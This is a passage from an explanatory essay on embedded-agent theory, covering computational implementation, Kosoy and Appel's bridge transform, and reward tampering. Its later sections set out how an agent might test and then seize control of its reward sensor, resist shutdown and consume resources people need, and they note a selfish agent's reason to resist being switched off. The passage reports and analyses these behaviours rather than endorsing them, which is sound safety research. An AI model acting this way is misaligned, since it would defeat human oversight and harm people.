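In all these cases, the rock's "computation" is in the labels. A robot could try to exclude such mappings by penalizing their length, as it does for other bridges. That works against a list with a separate label for every step, but a short mapping can contain the whole program, run it, and use the rock only to keep time. It then gives the rock's states the labels that the computation requires.

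Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, closes this loophole by limiting how much computation a mapping may do. He imagines using a waterfall to play chess. Somebody has to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, then translate the final state into a move. With the right mapping, the result is always a good move. Aaronson conjectures that the waterfall contributes nothing, meaning that for any chess program that can consult it, there is another that plays as well and about as fast without it. He hasn't proved this, though it is hard to doubt.

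His general rule is that the mapping must use a kind of computation too weak to solve the problem by itself. A pocket calculator passes when it multiplies two numbers below 1,000, because the mapping only has to specify which key stands for which digit and how to read the display. To read the same products off a rock, we would need either a table with a million entries or a mapping that does the multiplication itself. The rule doesn't settle very easy cases, such as whether a rock runs a program that copies its input, because every mapping can do that. Jeff Buechner also restricts interpretations to computationally realistic ones in *Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, which would rule out, for example, reading the solution to the halting problem off a rock.

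### Encrypted minds

In October 2025, Jessica Taylor published an argument that makes trouble for limits of this kind. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, which Craig Gentry first announced in 2009. The computer receives scrambled data and produces a scrambled answer, and only someone with the key can read either. Aaronson had already asked what this might imply for debates about the meaning of computations. Taylor's argument runs roughly as follows:

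1. A digital computer running the right program can have a mind, with beliefs about the world.
2. If we encrypt that computation and keep the key next to the computer, the mind is still there. Decrypting the output gives everything the mind would have produced anyway, so the encryption is just one more layer of software.
3. Moving the key a centimetre away doesn't remove the mind. Neither does the next centimetre, or any other up to a distance of a light year.
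4. Destroying the distant key doesn't remove the mind either, because what happens here can't depend on an event that far away.
5. So there could be a mind whose beliefs nobody could efficiently work out from a complete physical description of the world, even with a quantum computer.

Taylor inferred that reality contains more information or computing power than physics describes, or else that minds can know things that nobody could efficiently work out even from all of reality. She found the second possibility the least intuitive.

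Someone who thinks silicon can't support a mind will reject step 1, and someone who thinks a mind can depend on distant things will reject step 3 or 4. Step 5 also relies on the widely held but unproven belief that nobody can break the encryption quickly. The commenters mostly accepted the story about the key and disputed what follows from it. One compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and the light fully determines how a rainbow looks to someone, even if working that out from the position of every molecule is hopelessly difficult, and nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that the two cases need the same explanation and that encryption only makes the difficulty plain. Others readily accepted the possibility she liked least, since they saw no reason that knowing the physical state of a brain would make its contents easy to compute.

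The rainbow objection seems to answer the claim about reality, because a fact can be hard to compute and still be determined. But the argument does show that "an efficient mapping" can mean either one that exists or one that someone can find. With the key, the encrypted mind's states are fairly easy to read, and the mapping only decrypts them without doing any of the thinking. An efficient mapping therefore still exists after the last copy of the key is gone, but nobody can efficiently find it. The encrypted computer runs the program under a criterion that requires only that such a mapping exist. If someone must also be able to find the mapping, destroying the key stops the program from running, even though the computer carries on as before.

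Suppose the robot itself runs on encrypted hardware with a 128-bit key. (Real keys for this kind of encryption are much longer.) The key adds only 128 bits to the robot's bridge hypothesis. But if the robot has to find the key by trial and error, trying every possible key at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years. A robot with unlimited computing power could locate itself in its physical hypothesis, but a real one could not, although both would know what they were perceiving.

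### Does simplicity count against computation?

Taylor's argument is about the time a mapping takes. An argument from November 2025 instead uses the mapping's length to conclude that people who prefer simple hypotheses should doubt that computation determines experience. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction) reconstructs this argument from a talk by cube_flipper, a blogger on consciousness. In this version, a hypothesis that predicts someone's experience has three parts: a physical model of the whole world, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a "phenomenal bridge" that maps any such region to the experience there, if there is one.

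Some theories identify experience with a physical quantity, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. The post calls these theories physicalist, a narrower use of the word than in "physicalist agent". Their bridge only has to pick out that quantity. A computationalist bridge also starts with physical quantities, but must then connect them through logic gates, machine code and programming languages to the relevant program.

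Suppose, for illustration, that reading off the field takes 300 bits. A computational read-out might take 300 bits for the voltages and 200 for each of four layers, or 1,100 in total. If both bridges fit the person's experience equally well, Solomonoff induction gives the physical one 2^800 times the probability of the other.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* takes the argument seriously but rejects its conclusion. The obvious reply is that a bridge wouldn't need to describe each layer if there were a short general theory of implementation, which could determine whether a physical system runs a given program however many layers lie in between. If that theory took 350 bits, the physical bridge's advantage would shrink from 800 bits to 50. The post concedes that the theory would have to be at least as short as the physical read-out to eliminate the advantage, which is a demanding condition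 when both start from physics. It also suggests that the right definition of implementation may be simple but not computable, in which case no program in Solomonoff's mixture could contain it.

One commenter pointed out that the comparison changes if the hardware does. If a person keeps moving to new kinds of hardware while the same program continues, a physical bridge may need a new read-out each time. At 300 bits each, read-outs for four kinds of hardware take 1,200 bits, more than the 1,100 for the computational bridge. Defenders of the physical theory can answer that the person's experience would change with the hardware, even if the person sincerely denied it, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would prove them wrong.

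This answer doesn't work for the robot's percepts, because an engineer can check them after each hardware change. A robot that expects repairs therefore has good reason to prefer a computational bridge, even if it takes more bits at first. The robot still needs the general theory, which researchers haven't agreed on. One candidate is Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform, which turns beliefs about computations and physics into beliefs about which computations physics runs.

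## The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel test whether a world runs a program by supposing that the program had given a different answer. The world runs the program if something physical would then have been different too, but if everything could have stayed the same, there is no reason to think that it does. The bridge transform makes this test precise and covers cases in between, such as a program with at least a 50 percent chance of running. A robot can apply it to its own program to look for itself in a physical hypothesis without needing an address.

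### Choosing by the worst case

The test relies on a kind of uncertainty that a single probability can't represent. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning behind the test, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It judges each action by the distribution under which that action does worst.

Suppose the robot can leave a room by a door or a ramp. It always loses 5 points if it takes the ramp. If it tries the door, it loses 10 points when the door is locked and nothing otherwise. The robot knows only that the probability that the door is locked is between 0.2 and 0.6. The worst expected loss from trying the door is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, so the robot takes the ramp. A robot that assumed the middle value, 0.4, would expect to lose 4 points at the door and would try it.

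Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An agent inside the world especially needs it, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself, so none of its detailed hypotheses will be exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent's error about one thing can spoil what it learns about another. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that receives one bit a day. One of its hypotheses is correct about the even days but treats the odd days' bits as fair coin tosses, when only a third of them are ones. This mismatch can prevent the agent from ever settling on the correct hypothesis about the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days' bits unspecified. As long as the true distribution is in its set, it will do at least as well on average as in the worst case over that set.

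In Kosoy and Appel's sets, a mixture of any two members is also a member. The weights in a member may add up to less than one, and lowering any of them gives another member. If losses are never negative, these incomplete members don't affect a choice like the one between the door and the ramp, but they matter for the bridge transform, which sometimes deletes weight.

### Answers and physical states

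A physicalist hypothesis, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, combines beliefs about mathematics with beliefs about physics. The mathematical part uses Γ, the set of all conceivable combinations of outputs for a fixed, finite list of programs. If the list has one program that outputs 0 or 1, Γ has two members. With twenty such programs, it has about a million. Most members include at least one wrong output, such as 16 for a program that computes 7 × 9. Members also include outputs for programs that never stop, which does no harm because nothing in the world could contradict them.

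The physical part uses Φ, the set of possible physical states. A state can be the whole history of a world. All the agent's hypotheses share the same Γ, but each has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe tiles and another quantum fields.

The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of ways to weight the pairs (y, x), where y is a member of Γ and x a member of Φ. Because the weights apply to pairs, Θ can link mathematical facts to physical ones. If the robot types a long sum into a calculator, it knows neither the answer nor what the display will show, but it expects the two to match. Kosoy calls such links entanglement, though they have nothing to do with quantum mechanics. The bridge transform determines which programs a world runs entirely from these links.

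### The definition

The bridge transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. α is the set of every y in Γ that is compatible with what the physical world has computed. If α has only one member, the world has computed the answer to every program on the list, and if α is the whole of Γ, it has computed nothing about them. For example, if every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9 but the members differ on the millionth digit of pi, the world has computed the product but not the digit. α can also represent partial information about an answer, such as that a program with three possible outputs doesn't output 2.

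The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), contains every weighting θ of the triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α, so whatever physics knows is true.
2. Take any rule s that replaces each y with some member s(y) of Γ. Apply it to all the triples and leave α and x alone. Delete the weight of any triple whose new y is outside its α, then drop α from the rest. The weighted pairs that remain must belong to Θ.

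In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where, from right to left, (s × id)∗ replaces the answers, χ deletes the triples that no longer fit and pr drops α.

The second condition means that answers may change freely as long as they agree with the information the physical world contains about them. If θ treats an answer as missing from that information, the hypothesis must also allow the same physical events with a different answer. One permitted rule leaves every y unchanged and deletes nothing, so dropping α has to lead back to Θ. The transform therefore adds claims about which programs run without changing the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics. Kosoy and Appel say that this reading didn't lead them to the definition, which they defend mainly by its mathematical properties.

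### One program and one lamp

Suppose the list has a single program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world has a single lamp, which ends up off or on. The robot doesn't know what the program outputs and assigns no probabilities to the two outputs. It believes that if the output is 0, the lamp is off with probability 0.7 and on with probability 0.3. If the output is 1, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

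Suppose the output is 0 and all the weight goes to "not run", which means α = {0, 1}. The weight is then 0.7 on the lamp being off and 0.3 on its being on. If the output changes to 1, nothing is deleted, since 1 is in α, so "output 1, lamp off" gets a weight of 0.7. The hypothesis allows at most 0.2 there, so this weighting fails the second condition. To pass, "not run" can have at most 0.2 with the lamp off and 0.3 with it on, which is the smaller of the two probabilities in each case. The other 0.5 has to go to "run", with α = {0}, and is deleted when the output changes to 1, since 1 is not in that α.

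| | Lamp off | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Most that "not run" can have | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Left for "run" if the output is 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left for "run" if the output is 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

We can get this result more quickly from the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of their absolute differences, here ½ × (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two outputs and a robot that knows nothing about which output is right, the most weight "not run" can have is one minus this distance, which is again 0.5.

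They also prove that such a pair of distributions can be split into a part that ignores the output and a part that depends on it, and that the smallest possible weight on the second part equals the distance between the distributions. In this example, half the weight can go to a lamp that is off with probability 0.4 whatever the output, and half to a lamp that displays the output. If the output is 0, the lamp is then off with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, as required.

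If the lamp always displayed the output, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly run. If the lamp ignored the output, the distance would be 0 and all the weight could go to "not run". The transform treats Putnam's rock like the second lamp, provided the hypothesis says the rock would have gone through the same states whatever the program's answer. Relabelling those states changes nothing, because the labels aren't part of Θ.

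The transform depends only on answers, not on how a machine reaches them. A world that runs insertion sort therefore also counts as running merge sort, which is the result Oesterheld objected to. Designers could avoid this by adding programs to the list that output intermediate states, such as the contents of the memory after ten steps, but they would then have to decide which states matter.

### Why ordinary probabilities fail

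Suppose the robot instead gives each output a probability of one half, and the lamp ignores the program and is equally likely to be off or on. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of one quarter. Nothing suggests that the program runs, so we would like to give all the weight to "not run". But if we change every output to 0, the pairs with output 0 have a total weight of 1, and the hypothesis allows them only one half. If the weights have to add up to one, "not run" can't have any weight. Kosoy summarized this in reply to a reader by saying that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program is always running.

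The same thing happens when an agent is certain of an answer. If the robot is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, none of its hypotheses allow any other answer, so 2 + 2 counts as running in every world it considers. Whether a program counts as running then seems to depend on what the agent knows, although the theory was supposed to give the observer no special place. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so any fact it has learned is recorded there. They regard this idea as promising but still in need of a formal theory. The idea doesn't seem to help with worlds that don't contain the agent.

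### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code, G, is a program that takes a history h of actions and percepts and outputs the next action. The list of programs includes G(h) for every possible history h. If a world runs G(h), the agent exists there and has had the percepts in h.

Kosoy's example is an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two cases, one in which its program would respond to a red room by raising the left hand and one in which it would raise the right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, then something in that world behaves according to the program's response to a red room, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The hypothesis might also predict a green room, in which case the agent sees red in one place and green in another.

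The transform doesn't count copies, so it treats a world that runs the program on a red room once the same as a world that does so 80 times. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies means anything. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps two servers side by side do too. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, and it is hard to say where two copies become one. The thickness of a computer's wires, which mattered in Christiano's example, doesn't affect the transform either.

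To choose between policies, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which G's answers match a given policy, and works out the worst expected loss for that part. This step also fails with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian robot gives itself a 10 percent chance of taking the ramp, which loses 5 points. Keeping only that part leaves a tenth of the weight, and the missing weight adds no loss, so the expected loss for the ramp comes out as half a point. The robot would tend to favour whatever it had thought itself least likely to do. If it has Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, its set includes members that put all the weight on the ramp, so the worst case is the correct 5 points.

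Someone could run the robot's program on a history that never happened. If the robot had to allow for this whenever it acted, it couldn't trust its memories and so couldn't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a tentative rule that a policy is responsible only for histories the world has built up in order, with the program running at every earlier stage and choosing the recorded actions. Switching the robot off overnight doesn't break this sequence, because its list of percepts resumes where it stopped.

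Worlds that never run the robot's program have little influence on its choices, because nothing it does makes a difference there. The robot therefore favors theories that predict its existence, which Kosoy and Appel thought a Cartesian agent couldn't do. Worlds that run the program on every possible history also usually have little influence, because everything happens in them whatever the robot decides.

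As a basic check on the theory, Kosoy and Appel prove that a selfish physicalist agent gives every policy the same expected loss as a Cartesian agent would, provided there is a sharp boundary between agent and environment and nobody simulates the agent elsewhere. The result changes if the agent runs simulations of itself, because a physicalist agent should expect to have the simulated percepts.

### More detail, more programs

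In the lamp example, "not run" could have at most half the weight. Moving weight from "not run" to "run" never breaks either condition, so the probability that the program runs is at least 50 percent and could be as high as 100. Even if the lamp doesn't depend on the program at all, the transform never implies that the program isn't running.

Kosoy and Appel accept this because a world may contain details that the agent hasn't noticed. Suppose the robot finds an indicator light beside the lamp that always displays the program's output. With the indicator included in Φ, the distance between the two distributions rises from 0.5 to 1, and the program certainly runs. If the robot had earlier concluded that the program had a 50 percent chance of not running, it would have been wrong. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding detail to Φ can rule out possibilities in the transform but never add new ones.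 The same is true of narrowing Θ. Added detail makes no difference if it depends on the program only through what the agent already knew. For example, a random flicker that occurs whenever the lamp is on gives the robot no further information about which programs run.

But this restricts what the robot can want. It can care about making programs run but not about preventing them from running. Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the robot's designers assign a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot switches on the computer, the program runs and the loss is 10. If it leaves the computer off, the program may still be running somewhere unseen, and since the robot goes by the worst case, the loss is again 10. The robot therefore has no reason to leave the computer off. If the program instead simulates someone happy, and the loss is 10 when it doesn't run and 0 when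 it does, switching the computer on lowers the worst-case loss from 10 to 0.

Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle says that if the answers stay the same, running more programs can never increase the loss. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, the worst outcome must be seeing neither and the best must be seeing both. The agent can prefer red to green, or the reverse.

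For a selfish agent, death must be the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make the outcome worse. In one version of the theory, the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy. If one copy has a loss of 2 and another a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 2. When a copy's life ends early, the agent counts it as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Such an agent would have a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and adding a separate world full of misery doesn't make the outcome worse.

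People don't seem to be like this, since most can imagine a life or a world that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible explanations, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, and may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical world.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent may rank it above the worst outcome because it gives some weight to an afterlife.
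- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

One reader tentatively defended the principle by suggesting that evolution made people avoid intense suffering so strongly that they sometimes prefer not to exist, and that this preference might not survive ideal reflection. About a year after publication, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

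A critic argued in April 2023 that the problem lies in infra-Bayesianism itself. A big universe may contain a great deal of hidden suffering and pleasure, but an ordinary agent has no reason to expect more of one than the other, so it still tries to prevent suffering. An agent that plans for the worst case in effect assumes that the quarks are already full of torture and contain no ice cream, so it can't reduce the torture and can only add ice cream. The critic thought that counting every additional copy in full might fix this, but that physicalism would then need rebuilding, because it relies on further copies adding little or nothing.

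Kosoy and Appel thought an AI that obeyed the principle would usually still do nearly what its user wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but they expected such a choice to arise only after some earlier disaster. It might also create several separate worlds, only one of them good. They found one situation that would encourage this, in which an AI serves several people and might build a world for each. Alice's ideal world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

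### The conservative bridge transform

A revised theory that appeared with proofs in April 2025 uses Kosoy's mathematics but drops the monotonicity principle. It starts from the original transform and keeps only the weightings in which the physical world contains as little information as possible about computations, meaning that enlarging any α or adding any weight would break a condition. It then adds back the weightings that the condition about changing answers requires, along with their mixtures. The resulting conservative bridge transform in effect assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be.

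If the lamp program's output is 0, the original transform allows every weighting that puts at least half the weight on "run". Among the weightings that add up to one, the conservative transform allows only the one that puts exactly half there. If the lamp ignores the program, the conservative transform implies that the program doesn't run. With this transform, the robot that could simulate a person in pain expects a loss of 10 with the computer on and 0 with it off, so it leaves the computer off. Death no longer has to be the worst outcome, and a selfish agent's loss can depend on all its copies, not just the luckiest.

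The revised hypotheses must still be consistent about what runs. If one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, at least in part. If two programs are logically equivalent, a world must run both or neither. The new transform can produce every hypothesis that meets these requirements, including ones in which some programs definitely don't run.

The conservative transform loses one of the guarantees about refinement. Suppose there is only one possible physical state, so the state carries no information, and the robot doesn't know whether a program outputs 1 or 2. The conservative transform then implies that the program isn't running. Now suppose the robot becomes certain that the output is 1. The transform treats every fact the robot is certain of as recorded in the physical state, so it now implies that the program is running. The robot has only narrowed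 its beliefs, but it has reached a conclusion it had previously ruled out. The original transform avoids this because it doesn't rule out that the program is running while the robot is still unsure of the output.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 but set it aside because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects a real limit. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that one isn't, because it can never inspect every detail of the world. The conservative transform therefore lets a robot assume by default that a program isn't running, even though it can't confirm this. People assume the same about a program when they switch off the computer, so this seems a better starting point than the worst case. But an agent that relied on this assumption would be wrong wherever programs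 run unnoticed.

### What remains unproved

Both versions use finite sets of programs and physical states. The original transform changes smoothly as a finite hypothesis changes, but not when the hypothesis involves continuous quantities. Suppose a program's output moves a pointer slightly to the left or to the right. However small the movement, the two positions are different physical states, so the distance is 1 and the program certainly runs. When the movement reaches zero, the distance jumps from 1 to 0. Kosoy has since developed a mathematical structure for infinitely many programs.

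Applying the theory to our universe also requires a version for quantum mechanics. Kosoy described one to Filan in which every measurable quantity has a value, with the usual quantum probabilities for each quantity on its own and complete Knightian uncertainty about the correlations between them. Several proofs in the fuller treatment use the monotonicity principle, and it is unclear from the account of the revised theory how much of that treatment still holds.

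As of April 2025, the framework's biggest gap was still its lack of a theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel hoped that shorter hypotheses would let a physicalist agent learn faster, but they didn't prove it. In the interview, Kosoy thought a simple result was within reach. If the agent can run an experiment, at little loss, that reveals which world it is in, it should lose about as much overall as if it had known from the start.

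In later notes, Kosoy, who has renamed the theory formal computational realism, proposes a definition of successful learning. The definition includes no guarantees about physics, because a single irreversible mistake can end the experiment. Instead, the agent learns about mathematics by running trial calculations on its own computer, then writes a program to deal with the outside world. The notes contain no proof that an agent can meet this definition.

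Kosoy and Appel say that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, and so no extra bits to specify them, but this is also uncertain. The robot's search for its own source code succeeds only if Θ ties the program's answers to the right physical states. These ties might follow from the laws of physics by logic alone, because a good enough mathematician could work out that a certain arrangement of charges computes G. A robot with limited computing power can't work this out for every arrangement, so it would have to guess some of the ties, and each guess would be a kind of bridge hypothesis. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should start out open to any tie and let evidence narrow them down, but nobody has yet specified that prior in full or counted how many bits the ties would take.

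The theory also assumes that only computations have value. Kosoy and Appel adopted this assumption because each hypothesis has its own Φ, so a loss function that referred to physical states would need a translation for each hypothesis, which would bring back bridge rules. Γ is common to all hypotheses, so a loss function defined on computations needs no translation. But the assumption also means that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a perfect simulation of it, so the theory can't represent a preference for a real garden over a computer that simulates one. Kosoy told Filan that people might object to this or might find it liberating, since they would no longer have to work out what separates a simulation from the real thing.

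## Whether the agent protects its sensors or the world

Someone who builds a robot to look after a garden wants the garden to do well, and wouldn't be satisfied with a simulated one. But the robot learns how the garden is doing only from its percepts. Suppose one of these is a score that rises when the plants are healthy. The robot can value the garden's health and treat the score as evidence of it, or it can value the score itself. While the sensor works, the robot waters the same plants in either case. Once the robot can reach the sensor, the two goals lead to different actions, because tampering with the sensor could raise the score without helping the plants.

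Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne analysed this choice in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent picks actions to maximise a number called the reward, which it receives along with its other percepts. Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so what follows is not the result of a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

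Under the distal hypothesis, the agent's reward is the number that the box displays, while under the proximal hypothesis it is the number that the camera records. Both hypotheses fit every past reward exactly, because the camera has always recorded the number that the box displayed. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen traces the terms to the problem of distal content, the philosophical question of why a thought about a dog is about the dog when light and nerve signals come between the dog and the thought.

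These are two bridge hypotheses about a single percept, and an experiment can distinguish them. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent covers it with a piece of paper marked 1. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent will get 1, because the camera reads the number on the paper. Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Decoder that the agent will then remember a reward that didn't match the box, and will concentrate on the number its camera reads.

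### From testing the signal to securing it

The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly convinced of the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the difference costs it little.
5. Its possible actions include some plan that would give it lasting control over its reward.
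6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test with the paper. After that, the agent does best if the camera sees a 1 forever, and it can always do a little more to ensure this, in case an asteroid hits the camera or people take the paper away. Every defence uses energy that people need to grow food and do everything else. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave people no energy to live on.

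One of the interviewers thought the agent might do something much easier, such as overwriting the part of its memory that stores the reward. Cohen replied that the agent would still have to stop people from switching it off, so it would need the defences anyway.

Assumption 3 depends on what else the agent has to model. Suppose it gives shorter hypotheses more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. An agent that works with cameras and computers already has a model of them, so the proximal hypothesis might take only three more bits than the distal one, which gives it a probability of one in nine. A chess program's model contains only a board. A proximal hypothesis would have to add a planet, a computer and some people who check the result. If this took 100 more bits, the probability would be about 10⁻³⁰. Cohen accepts that such a program would simply try to win at chess.

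Designers could try to teach the agent the distal reading by holding up pieces of paper during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But the rule "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" also fits that training, and it is only slightly longer than the rule without the exception. Cohen thought people might be able to add enough such complications to make the proximal hypothesis negligible, and wanted someone to investigate this.

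### When tampering pays

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an easy test matters. Suppose tampering is worth 1 a day if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, while honest work is worth 0.9 a day either way. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of p, tampering is worth p a day on average. An agent that can't run a test will therefore tamper only if p is above 0.9, so it will work honestly if p is one in nine.

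Suppose the agent can find out whether the proximal hypothesis is true with a test that takes one day and earns nothing. Afterwards it will earn 1 a day by tampering if the hypothesis is true, and 0.9 a day by working if it is false. Over N days it expects to earn (N − 1) × (0.9 + 0.1p) if it tests and 0.9N if it works honestly throughout. Testing is better whenever p is above 9/(N − 1).

| Days the agent cares about | Testing beats honest work if p is above |
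|---|---|
| 10 | never |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009% |

An agent that starts at one in nine should run the test if it cares about more than 82 days. Because its reward does come through the camera, the test will favour the proximal hypothesis, and the agent will tamper from then on. So if a test sacrifices little reward and the future is long enough, even an agent that starts out 99 percent sure of the distal hypothesis can end up tampering. For the chess program, p is so small that no realistic number of days would justify a test.

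An agent that cares only about the next ten days never finds the test worthwhile, which is one reason Cohen regards short-sighted agents as safer. He also warns that an agent that cares only about the reward it gets before a timer runs out may try to break the timer.

The calculation assumes that nobody objects to the test. If there were more than a 10 percent chance that people would respond by switching the agent off for good, honest work would be better at any value of p, because tampering can add at most 0.1, the difference between 0.9 and 1. Supervision would therefore deter an agent that expected to lose a fight over the camera, but assumptions 5 and 6 describe an agent that expects to win.

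### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the idea that trained systems want reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). During training, a separate program uses the reward to adjust the system, but the system itself may never perceive the reward or have a concept of it. The podcast's host compared this to dog breeding. If you keep breeding the dog in each litter that does a trick best, you will eventually get dogs that are very good at it, but none of them will have learned that anyone was choosing. A system trained with the magic box might pursue the state of the world, the number on the box, the number in the camera or something else that coincided with high rewards.

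Cohen replied that some tasks force an agent to work out its goal as it acts. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it perceives, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it can tamper with its view of the score. Likewise, a chat assistant with no concept of reward might aim to hear "perfect, that's great", and could find other ways to make its microphone pick up those words. Cohen also doubted that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

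The reply about video games is convincing for agents that keep learning from a signal while people use them. It is weaker for a system that learns nothing after training, because there may be no signal left for it to secure. Cohen's doubt is harder to assess. If a system never gets a chance to tamper during training, pursuing the number on the box and pursuing the number in the camera earn the same rewards, so the rewards can't reinforce one more than the other.

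Human evolution seems to support Turner. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't plan their lives around that goal, and many use contraception. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks, for instance, haven't existed long enough for evolution to change how people behave. A training program with a model of the world could test a system on imagined situations, including ones where its usual habits would stop earning reward.

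Designers might also break assumption 2 on purpose. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the plausible hypothesis that predicts the least reward for it. In the example with the payoffs, the agent would judge tampering by the distal hypothesis, under which tampering earns no reward, so it would work honestly. This depends on the agent still considering the distal hypothesis plausible. If somebody accidentally put a piece of paper in front of its camera, the agent would have evidence against that hypothesis without running a test.

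### Agents that choose their own percepts

The same problem affects agents that have other goals than reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program that can replace what the environment would have shown it. They consider four agents:

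| Agent | What it tries to maximise | How it uses the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
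| Knowledge seeker | The number of hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward seeker must first become confident that the box exists. Suppose it assigns this probability P, and honest work earns 0.9 on average in a world with a box. Its expected reward is at least P if it uses the box and at most 0.9P + (1 − P) if it doesn't, since it might earn as much as 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P passes 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. If honest work earned only 0.5, it would start by the time P passed two thirds.

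The prediction seeker predicts perfectly by overwriting its percepts, much as Csaky's agents can predict something by overwriting it. The knowledge seeker gains little from the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments and don't claim to have proved them all rigorously.

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program, because it can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as the program survives. The reward seeker needs to change only one number to delude itself, so it can still watch the world. An agent that had to blind itself to use the delusion box might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or removing threats.

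### Valuing inferred states

An agent could instead value the state of the world it infers from its percepts. People often do this. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) writes that he believes his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them, and that he cares about the dogs themselves. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

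His proposal has two steps. The agent first uses its history h, which records both its actions and its observations, to learn a model q of the world. It then calculates the utility of that history from the model's hidden states z:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here u_q is the utility of the states in the model, and Σ adds up the possibilities, each weighted by its probability. The history has to include actions so that the agent can account for an observation that came from its own delusion box.

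Hibbard tests this in a world of three bits. At every step, the second bit copies the previous value of the first, and the third copies the previous value of the second. The first becomes 1 if the old second and third bits differed and 0 if they matched, with a 1 percent chance of the opposite. The agent sees the first and third bits, unless it switches on a delusion box and chooses the two values it sees instead. It earns 1 whenever its guess matches the second bit, which it never sees. It can infer that this bit exists because the two visible bits usually go through a cycle of seven steps, and two bits have only four combinations.

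While the agent watches, it always knows the next value of the second bit, since that bit copies the first. If it switches on the box, it is certain for one more step, 99 percent sure at the step after that, and eventually can only guess. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the box off. The proof relies on the 1 percent of randomness, because in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the cycle could stop watching and still predict the bit with certainty.

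In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the delusion box as tampering with the input to a reward function, and credit Hibbard with a way to avoid it. An agent might also rewrite the reward function itself. Hibbard argues that, under some common assumptions, an agent wouldn't do this, because it would judge the change by the utility function it already had.

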